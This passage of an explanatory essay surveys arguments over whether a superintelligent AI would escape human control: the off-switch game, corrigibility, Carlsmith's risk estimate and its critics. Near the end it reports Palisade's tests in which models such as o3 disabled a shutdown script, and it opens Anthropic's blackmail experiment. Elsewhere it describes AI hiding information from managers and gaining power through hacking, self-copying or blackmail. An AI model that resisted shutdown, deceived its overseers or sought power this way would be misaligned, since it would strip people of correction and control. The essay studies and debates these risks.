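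Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope develop the point in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). A network that has learned to recognise the cats in its training photographs could get new photographs wrong in vastly more ways than it could get them right, so someone who only counted the possibilities would expect it to fail. In practice, such networks usually recognise new cats quite well, because training favours some solutions over others. A count that ignores this is a poor guide to the result.

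Today's chatbots also learn from human writing. Companies first train them to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then adjust them using ratings of their answers from people and other AI systems. A system that has processed millions of apologies, love letters and complaints has learned far more about human concerns than the imaginary sand-counter would need. This makes it much less plausible that a superintelligence developed from one would have a goal as alien as counting sand.

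But the same collection includes con men's emails and dictators' speeches, and a system learns to predict those too. Companies also increasingly train systems on long tasks, such as writing software, by rewarding results. This training is more like the boat race than like reading, and the larger its share of the total, the less reassurance people can take from the love letters in the collection.

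### The case for expecting everyone to die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, make the strongest pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody can inspect one to learn its aims. They expect training that rewards success on hard problems to produce systems that pursue goals tenaciously, because tenacity helps solve such problems. But those goals will be only loosely related to what the trainers intended.

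They support this with a comparison to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar helped because sweet food supplied energy. Their descendants invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the taste but supply almost no energy, and contraceptives, which allow sex without children. Nobody watching hunter-gatherers would have predicted these inventions. A superintelligence might likewise behave as its trainers hoped until it became capable enough to satisfy its real preferences in a way they had never imagined.

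Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a world of happy, free people would almost never be the most efficient way for a superintelligence to get what it most wanted. People would be using energy and materials that it could put to other purposes, and they might build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had already called this "the obvious thing that would happen" in a 2023 passage that Gallow quotes. Their prediction applies to machines built with present methods and knowledge, so it leaves open whether people could one day build a safe one.

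The comparison with evolution offers some support to both sides. Natural selection also favoured parents who cared for their children, and most parents still do, long after the invention of contraception. Engineers, unlike natural selection, can plan ahead, question and test a system, and retrain it if they notice a bad habit. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this works only until the system is clever enough to hide the habit or resist the training. If so, much depends on how early the habit appears.

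A machine with strange preferences also wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that could spread through the solar system would give up very little by leaving people alone, and might do so if it cared about them even slightly. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that a man with $170 billion won't give you $77 just because he would never miss it. But many rich people do give money to strangers because they care a little about them. His reply is convincing about a machine that doesn't care about people at all, but it doesn't show that training would produce one.

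Anyone who is nearly certain of the conclusion has to be nearly certain of each step. If someone gives each of four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a probability of about 41%. That is far from certain, but hardly anyone would board an aeroplane if the risk of a crash were that high.

### Reasons to expect good motives

AI companies now try to give their systems good values, whereas Bostrom imagined engineers struggling to specify any human value at all. In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, a long document that describes the character the company hopes its model Claude will have and that it uses in training. The document relies mostly on explanations, with only a few absolute rules, because the company hopes that a system that has learned the reasons will behave well in situations nobody foresaw. OpenAI publishes a similar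 document, the Model Spec, and has trained models to reason about written safety rules before they answer.

There is good reason to think this could work. A language model can already describe in detail how an honest and considerate person would behave, because it has learned from many descriptions of such people. Trainers may only need to make it consistently behave that way, which sounds much easier than creating concern for others from scratch. Good qualities also tend to go together in human writing. A character who returns a lost wallet is seldom cruel later in the story, so a system trained to be honest in its everyday work may also become somewhat kinder.

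Companies also develop these systems in stages and sell them to millions of people, who complain when something goes wrong. This gives trainers far more chances to correct faults than if the first system they built were a superintelligence. But customers only complain about faults they notice, and a system that tells people what they want to hear may even sell better.

The case for optimism doesn't require training to produce a perfect character. Most people trust their doctors without thinking them perfect, partly because a typical doctor's decency withstands the temptations of the job. A superintelligence would face much stronger temptations. It might be able to deceive everyone who checked its work, and its developers might ask it to design its successor, which could inherit and magnify any small flaw. Nobody has yet trained an AI's character under those conditions, so a chatbot's good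 behaviour is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

Anthropic relies on human oversight as well as good character. In its constitution, it asks Claude to give very high priority, for now, to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems, even where Claude might judge it ethical to do otherwise. The company explains that its training is imperfect and that a model could have mistaken values without knowing it.

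## Could people stay in control of a machine more intelligent than they are?

If training can leave a machine with mistaken values, people need to be able to notice and correct them. This gets harder when the machine is better than they are at planning, persuading and finding mistakes. Nobody has tried to do this with a superintelligence, so both optimists and pessimists argue from cases in which one party understands more than the other.

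### Gorillas, babies, patients and voters

Pessimists often begin with what Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem. According to You On AI's *Stuart Russell*, the ancestors of gorillas and humans split about ten million years ago. Humans became much more intelligent, and the future of gorillas now depends on human choices. Russell asks why people would fare any better than gorillas if they created something substantially more intelligent than themselves.

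Gorillas didn't design humans, though. They had no say in what our ancestors wanted, and no chance to test them or switch them off. People who build a machine start with all of these advantages, even if they can't choose its goals as directly as they would like. Gorillas also don't always do badly. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand, largely because people decided to protect them. A weaker species can evidently do well under a stronger one that cares about it, but the gorillas couldn't do anything if people decided to stop protecting them.

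Geoffrey Hinton challenges people to name a less intelligent thing that controls a more intelligent one. He knows of only one example, a baby controlling its mother. According to Fortune (2025), he told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that developers should use this relationship as a model. He expects any clever AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, so he wants developers to make it care for people as a mother cares for her child, rather than try to dominate it. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying that "an assistant is someone you can fire" but "you can't fire your mother". It also calls the idea sexist, although the argument would work equally well with fathers.

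Hinton told Zhao (2025) in an interview that maternal instincts took an enormous amount of evolution to shape, and that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying. According to Entrepreneur, he doesn't know how engineers could produce similar instincts.

A baby controls very little. It can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning, but she decides what it eats and where it lives, and it can't correct or replace her if she decides badly. People with a motherly superintelligence might be safe and well looked after, but they would have lost control of it. Hinton seems willing to accept this. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him as saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

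Adults also keep some control over people who know far more than they do, without relying on maternal instinct. A patient can refuse an operation, ask another surgeon, or sue. Most voters couldn't check a central bank's forecasts, but they can elect a government that changes the bank's instructions or appoints a new governor. Surgeons and central bankers share many interests with everyone else, because they also fall ill and have mortgages.

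Some of these protections could also work with a machine. People could have a second machine check the first, provided that the two didn't share the same faults or work together. They could reject its recommendations as long as it didn't carry them out itself. It's less certain that they could dismiss it. If a central banker refuses to leave, her staff take orders from her successor and the guards keep her out. People could dismiss a machine in a similar way only while they controlled the buildings and electricity it needed and had another way to get its work done. A central banker also shares some interests with the public, such as having a mortgage to pay, but a machine's makers would have to build in any interests it shared with people.

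### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy is to leave the machine unsure about what people want, which would give it a reason to listen to them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls this uncertainty crucial to building provably beneficial machines of any level of intelligence.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when such a machine would not disable its off switch. The machine in the model tries to do whatever is best for a particular person, but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off.

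Suppose the machine thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person who can switch it off and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The machine therefore does best by waiting, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good and has no instinct to obey her, because her decision shows whether the action is good.

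Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*, which is greater than 4 only if *e* is below one third. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 2, and the machine would do better to ignore her. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

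The machine's own confidence matters too. The table uses the same payoffs but makes the machine increasingly sure that the action is good.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
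| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

In the last row, the machine would override someone who was wrong only once in every 400 decisions. A more intelligent machine would probably be more confident in its conclusions, and people would find its plans harder to judge. Both would weaken its reason to wait. If its confidence were justified, the person would be better off if it overruled her. But a machine that was confident and wrong would have little reason to respect the off switch when she most needed it.

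Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a machine too confident about what people want is hard to correct, but one that is too uncertain is ineffective, so designers can't solve the problem of control by making the machine doubt everything. Russell could reply that even a superintelligence would never be certain what eight billion people want, especially as they keep changing their minds. That seems right about humanity's wishes as a whole, but the machine might still be very sure about a particular action.

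A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the machine might have. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) again found that if the person is fallible, the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

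The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a helpful machine may have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting files that is compatible with only one version of an operating system, either the old or the new. The assistant knows which, but only the person knows which version her computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

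| Her computer runs | Value of running the old code | Value of running the new code |
|---|---|---|
| The old version | +3 | −5 |
| The new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user does best by saying yes when she has the new version and no when she has the old one, which is worth 1 on average. They can average 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since old code can do little harm.

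Few people would object to an assistant like that. But Garber and colleagues also proved that a machine that knows everything the person knows never gains by deferring to her. A superintelligence might know nearly everything she knows about most subjects, except perhaps her own wishes. People also can't rely on keeping themselves better informed, because in some versions of the game the machine defers to the person less when she has more information.

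### Why it is hard to build a machine that accepts correction

In these games the machine's goal is already to do what is best for the person. People most need an off switch when the machine has the wrong goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines whether such a machine could still be corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it or switch it off.

They doubted that a machine's uncertainty about its goal would be enough to keep it under control. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and expect to stop it by expressing dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The machine may be unsure what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist being switched off, because it is certain about the mistaken instruction and couldn't go on drugging people once it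 was off.

Soares and colleagues wanted a machine that would shut down when someone pressed a button and would not try to prevent or cause the press. Any new machines it built would have to obey the button too. Apart from this, it would do its job as well as possible. These requirements are hard to combine in a machine that always picks the action with the highest expected score.

For example, suppose the machine expects to score 100 points by finishing its work. If it would score only 20 by shutting down on request, it can score more by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If it would score 200 by shutting down, it can score more by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something frightening.

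Soares and colleagues found that an obvious solution, making the machine indifferent to shutdown, creates new problems. To make it indifferent, designers would compensate it after a shutdown with the score it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. Suppose the machine gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the machine scores 10, so the compensation for a shutdown would also be 10. The machine would get 10 points however the coin landed. A machine like this would try to get itself shut down whenever it had bad luck.

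It also would make no effort to ensure that the machines it built could be shut down. If it were running a building site, and cranes that didn't respond to the shutdown button were slightly cheaper, it would build those. Soares and colleagues didn't think penalties for bad behaviour would solve the problem either, since a clever machine would look for bad behaviour that the penalties didn't cover. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil, but they didn't find a solution themselves.

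The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proposed building machines that have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, and so have no reason to keep themselves running. Researchers have trained simple programs to behave like this in small grid games. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this indifference makes them less useful. If pressing a button extends a game from two moves to five, and the longer game offers far more coins, such a program still chooses the short game about half the time. Some people would accept a less useful superintelligence if they could switch it off, but a company with less cautious competitors might not.

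Hudson claims that the method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) avoids this loss for nearly any goal. The machine can refuse corrections without penalty, so it has no reason to try to prevent them. Its designers then score each action by how well it would have worked out if the machine had refused correction, and add a small bonus for accepting. The machine's best plan is then to do the same work as before and accept any correction.

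This seems to conflict with *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which proves that no single reward signal can meet all the requirements in every situation of a certain kind. But that proof is about machines that add up their rewards over time, whereas Hudson's machine considers only the reward for its next action. Hudson has tested the idea in grid games and by giving instructions to language models. To use it on a superintelligence, engineers would need a reliable way to make a trained system adopt the goal they had designed.

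Thorstad also thinks that researchers have exaggerated the danger. He argues that a request to shut down is a warning that something may be badly wrong, and that a machine with any respect for human wishes would take it seriously. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the mathematics as proof of a coming disaster, because the proofs don't show that a machine would ignore an urgent warning. He also gives the example of his dog, which picks up disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to. The dog doesn't always do what he wants, but it won't hurt him. This example is less reassuring, because people have bred dogs for thousands of years to get on with humans, and most dogs would lose a fight with their owner.

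### Supervising a machine with weaker ones

Even a machine that accepts every correction needs someone to notice when it is wrong. Supervisors have an advantage because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who needs an hour to solve a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. Researchers hope that people could supervise a very capable system with help from weaker AI systems they have more reason to trust. The weaker systems could divide its work into small pieces and point out doubtful steps. In another version, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges the debate.

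In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to train the far more capable GPT-4 on a range of language tasks. GPT-4 avoided some of the weaker model's mistakes. With the best method, it performed about as well as GPT-3.5, an intermediate model, but still worse than when it learned from correct answers. The methods worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires. A twenty-year economic plan is also harder to check than a sudoku, because its mistakes may not show for years.

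Supervisors can also look inside the machine. Anyone with access to a model can record its calculations, but these consist of billions of numbers without labels, and researchers are still learning what they mean. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, and it described carrying the one. When they traced the calculation, they found that the model had estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately, then combined the two. Inspection can therefore show that a system's account of itself is wrong, even when the system isn't lying. But the researchers said their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

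In another exercise that year, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate the model. Three teams found the aim. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or its training data, did not. The result is encouraging, but the organisers knew the aim and could tell the teams whether they were right. If a model picked up a bad aim by accident, nobody could tell the investigators that they had missed it.

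By late 2026, researchers could find some faults in existing models with these methods, but they couldn't produce a complete and reliable list of a large model's goals.

### Is control impossible?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that no method of controlling a more intelligent machine will ever be good enough. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that people can't have both complete control and complete safety, because the better a machine protects them from their own bad orders, the less they control it. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car that followed orders literally would stop in the middle of the motorway. A more sensible one would pull over at the first safe place, and one that understood people better would guess that the passenger needed a toilet and drive to the next rest stop. A car that acted on its own view of what was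 best for the passenger would drive to the gym without waiting for an order.

His proof that complete control is impossible uses the order "Disobey!" Obeying this order means disobeying, and disobeying it also means failing to follow it, so no machine can follow every possible order. Soldiers and waiters can't either, yet people manage them well enough. A machine that could not follow "Disobey!" but always stopped when told to would satisfy almost everyone who worries about control.

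Yampolskiy also draws on the theory of control systems. A thermostat turns on the heating only after the room has started to cool, so it can never keep the temperature constant. A slightly cool room does no harm, but he argues that small errors are not acceptable with a superintelligence, because one could destroy humanity. This is a much better argument than the paradox, and it resembles Wiener's warning about machines that finish before anyone can stop them. It means that people might have to get control right without a chance to learn from their mistakes, though it doesn't make control impossible.

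He also points out that a machine is unsafe if it obeys malicious people, and that if it refuses them, everyone else loses some control as well. But a machine could obey a court or an elected committee and refuse a lone user, though somebody would still have to choose the committee.

Yampolskiy quotes several people who disagree with him. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who study the theory of AI, think it may be nearly impossible to control a far more intelligent system that is trying to escape, but they point out that its designers choose its goals. Tobias Baumann, who writes about the risks of AI, put the chance of aligning advanced systems with their operators' goals at about 80%, after adjusting for more pessimistic views. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, thinks people could eventually solve the problem. He said he would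 feel very relaxed about humanity's chances if people had 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failing.

The researcher Paul Christiano argues that clearly defined problems of this sort are usually either solvable within ten years or provably impossible, so early failures are weak evidence of which this one is. He thinks even a proof of impossibility would help, because nobody wants to build a machine they can't align, and people could more easily agree not to build one. After such a proof, anyone who refuses a superintelligence only until scientists show that people can control it would be refusing it for good.

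## How does a considered analysis of the risk differ from the fear?

Nobody has shown whether people could control a superintelligence, so it is reasonable to worry about one. But people who are equally worried can expect quite different things to happen. The table compares what people commonly picture when they say a machine might turn on us with what researchers who have studied the problem tend to expect.

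| | The common picture | The researchers' version |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | The machine hates people or resents serving them | Its aim doesn't match what people want, and they are in its way |
| Trigger | It suddenly wakes up | A company trains it and puts it to work without noticing the fault |
| Body | Armed robots | Software that acts through networks, money and other people |
| Course | A war that everyone can see | A loss of control that may be gradual or go unnoticed |
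| Remedy | A hero destroys the machine | Better design and testing, and restraint about what to build |

Suppose a company has an AI system buy its raw materials and judges the system by how much it saves. The system saves more when managers don't interfere, so it learns to omit anything that might worry them from its reports. This can happen without the system becoming conscious, and while the managers think it is the best buyer they have ever had.

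A much more capable system could go considerably further without a body. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists ways it might gain power, including breaking into computers, renting computing power to run more copies of itself, and paying, persuading or blackmailing people to work for it. It could also gain a lot of power peacefully, by selling things people want to buy. A LessWrong forum post, *AI risk summary published in "The Conversation"*, points out that Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator has strength and armour but lacks extreme intelligence, the one quality people should worry about.

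People who fear a smarter machine are right that they would have an opponent. A machine seeking power would work against the people trying to stop it. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but as Carlsmith says, it isn't trying to spread. The machine might also behave well for years after its release, because an open attempt to gain power would risk detection.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that such a machine would win. After a serious failure, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or ban some systems. People have held back from human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons. But these remedies could come too late if AI improved very quickly, and a careful company might lose business to one that skipped expensive precautions.

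### The argument over *The Terminator*

Many people who work on AI risk dislike hearing it compared to *The Terminator*. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* quotes Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, who says that when the institute began talking about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". The institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* calls the fear of machines turning evil a red herring and compares people to ants on a site where someone wants to build a dam. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell complained that the media had misrepresented the danger, which "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". They were worried about releasing a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, with results that might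 be unpredictable and irreversible.

Others worry about ridicule. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people who picture robots with guns and a deep loathing for humanity conclude that the subject is silly. The blog post *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (skluug, 2022) disagrees with her, arguing that the film has the main point right, since people may create something more powerful than themselves that doesn't share their goals. Skynet attacks to protect itself, as Russell's coffee robot would, and not because it hates anyone.

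skluug also thinks the denials confuse people. If someone says that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines killing everybody, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. Films can help a cause, too. The philosopher Toby Ord recalls that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out when scientists were seeking support for tracking asteroids, and that the scientists got it.

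The columnist Matthew Yglesias agrees in *The case for Terminator analogies*, provided people remember that the useful part happens offscreen, when Skynet starts a nuclear war. In *Terminator 2* the heroes blow up the research that would lead to Skynet, but in the third film other people build it anyway. Yglesias thinks this is realistic, because armies that fear their rivals won't stop developing a weapon after one act of sabotage.

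The film's defenders are right about the motive, which critics most often attack. Their case is weaker on the trigger, since Skynet becomes dangerous the minute it becomes self-aware, and on the course of events, which is an open war that people can win. skluug admits that the film leaves out superintelligence and replies that the real danger would then be worse than *The Terminator*. That is fair, but a viewer who expects a war may not recognise the purchasing system's flattering reports as a warning.

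Some researchers do expect violence. In one scenario Paul Christiano has described, AI systems gain more and more influence, and his central examples include control of the military. A journalist wrote that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator*, but skluug points out that the journalist had taken "influence" to mean persuasion. A gradual loss of control could therefore end in violence very like the film's.

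### Six premises and a number

Carlsmith's report breaks the argument into six premises to estimate how likely any of this is and to pinpoint where people disagree, which a comparison with a film can't do. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true, and the last column gives the running product.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running total |
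|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
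| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022, about a year after he made the report public, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He left the six figures unchanged, so readers can't tell from the report which ones he had changed his mind about.

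He gives the premise about alignment only a 40% probability because training a system hard against any visible attempt to gain power might help a lot, and because he expects tests to reveal many faults before release. A system could pretend to be safer than it is, but he considers this a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be looking out for. He also gives 40% to the step from a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, to the end of human power everywhere, because he sees a big gap between the two.

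A reader who thinks alignment is much harder can raise that 40% to 80%, which doubles the answer to 10.3%. Another reader might treat the first two premises as certain because companies already sell AI agents. If Carlsmith's other figures stay the same, the answer becomes 9.9%. The two readers would reach similar answers for different reasons, and they would want different evidence before changing their minds. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%.

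Breaking up the argument also lets other researchers check parts of it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises and adds the precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are still in training.

The last premise is a value judgment, so someone who would be content for AI systems to inherit the Earth could accept every prediction in the table and still not consider the outcome a catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, and that some of them may deserve moral concern. He objects to people losing power by accident, before they understand what they are giving up.

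### Does a chain of premises hide the danger?

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks Carlsmith's estimate is much too low, partly because of how Carlsmith reached it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares points out that people who want to sound reasonable tend to give each step a probability of around one half. Multiplying six such probabilities gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 1 in 8, or 12.5%, whatever the subject.

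His example of the mistake is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him about a 2% chance of passing all six. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages has probably shown some strength that will help in the later ones, so the later probabilities should have risen steeply. Similarly, if people have already built and released a dangerous AI system, they may be bad at dealing with such systems generally.

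Soares also shows how the same method can make survival look unlikely. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% and multiplies them will conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving.

Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. He also argued that some predictions really do have many parts, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack, and that multiplying the probabilities is right in those cases. An argument should be divided where its real uncertainties are. If one underlying fact, such as Trump's talent for campaigning, makes several stages likely together, it should be a separate premise.

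The number of steps seems to explain little of this disagreement. Soares got 77% with a three-step version and about 69% with Carlsmith's six steps. Carlsmith's three-step version comes to 4.6%, almost the same as his longer one, though he had tried to keep the two consistent. The gap between 5% and 77% therefore comes mostly from their different beliefs about AI and people.

Carlsmith thinks that smaller AI disasters would probably come before a catastrophic one, and that people might learn from these warnings. Soares doubts that many systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they wasted the coronavirus pandemic, which he calls a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed out that several countries cut back on nuclear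 power after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

### Are the numbers only guesses?

Sceptics object that multiplying six guesses produces another guess, however precise it looks. Carlsmith largely agrees. He calls his probabilities subjective and unstable, and says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. His result ranged from about 1% with low figures for every premise to about 40% with high ones. He also worries that most people he discusses the subject with already share his concern, and that very specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong.

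So the 5% is a guess, not a measurement like the failure rate of a type of valve. But the sceptics' objection applies just as much to anyone who says the risk is practically zero, because that is also a guess, and usually one given without any working. Carlsmith gives numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" could mean 2% to one person and 50% to another without either noticing.

A deeper criticism is that some of the figures have weak reasons behind them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues, as Gallow does, that power can be useful without being worth pursuing. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To support Carlsmith's conclusion, someone has to show that machines would want power so much, and care so little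 about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

Thorstad doesn't think ordinary misalignment shows this. A machine that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but no one would need to fear it. The known cases of systems learning the wrong goal mostly involve simple programs, such as one that was supposed to open chests with keys but learned to collect the keys instead. He doubts that a system trained on nearly everything people have written would go wrong so crudely. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it wouldn't and gave sensible moral reasons.

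That answer is only weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, but Thorstad's main point is stronger. Small faults are common, but catastrophic ones would be so different that predicting them from small ones requires a separate argument. Thorstad doesn't offer a probability. A reader he persuades could cut Carlsmith's 40% for the alignment premise to, say, 10%, which would lower the overall estimate to 1.3%.

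### Telling an argued worry from a bare one

Carlsmith, Soares and Thorstad disagree widely, but each makes claims that others can check. People who argue for their worry explain how the harm would come about and what would make it less likely, and they worry more or less as the evidence changes. Someone who says only that machines always turn on their makers has offered none of this, so even if they are right, nobody else can tell.

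Carlsmith does well by these standards. He describes how a system might gain power, and he would worry less if AI improved slowly enough for people to learn from smaller failures. He also at least doubled his estimate of the risk within about a year, though he should have said what persuaded him. Soares is far more pessimistic, but he told Carlsmith he would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI arrived after 2070. Someone who would refuse even a safe machine isn't predicting harm, so these standards don't apply to them.

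Confident dismissals of the risk should have to meet the same standard as the fear, and many don't. Yglesias quotes a BBC article in which a researcher at Facebook says of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI that "that's not going to happen". The article's reasons were that the systems of the day could do little more than play board games and recognise faces, and were a long way from controlling a body. But a computer doesn't need a body to launch a missile. Reassurance based on what AI can't do yet also stops being valid once AI can do it, and people who offer it seldom say when that would be.

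MIT Technology Review's *AI's PR Problem* (2017) suggests that people would worry less if artificial intelligence had a less spooky name. They might, but a new name wouldn't change what the machines could do. The writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" means little because intelligence has many dimensions. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* replies that by this reasoning humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees either, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

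In the article that Dafoe and Russell were answering in 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that few of them saw AI as a threat to humanity. He had asked them when superintelligence would arrive, but not whether it was a threat. When 67.5% said that it would take more than 25 years, he treated this as beyond the foreseeable future. Russell had given the same answer, and he was worried. Nick Bostrom had asked about harm in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Replying to his critics, Etzioni apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom and maintained that people should judge the risk by data.

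LeCun and Zador's article in Scientific American is a better dismissal than any of these because it gives a mechanism. They claim that the drive to survive comes from evolution, which implies a prediction that can be tested. If an AI system given an ordinary task resisted being switched off, though nobody had told it to protect itself, they would have to explain why.

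## What have AI systems done so far that bears on the fear?

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested whether language models would resist being switched off. It gave the models a series of simple maths problems. According to Thorstad, the models were warned partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to switch them off. Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues at Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Models that resisted usually did so by disabling the script.

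OpenAI's o3 resisted being shut down in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it resisted in 7. In later tests of thirteen models, a few, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when the instructions forbade it.

LeCun and Zador could answer that none of this requires a survival instinct. The models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept being switched off, and some put the problems first. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reworded the instructions to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

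If that explanation is right, it supports Russell too, because his coffee robot disables its off switch only to get the coffee delivered. It's only partly reassuring, since people often give muddled instructions.

Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also points out that the pessimists' conclusion depends on future systems resisting shutdown even when that would lead to a catastrophe. The experiment didn't test this, since the models that resisted did so to finish math problems.

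### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic published a more alarming experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. The researchers gave a model control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody told the model to act on either fact. In the main comparison, the company was also abandoning the goal it had given the model.

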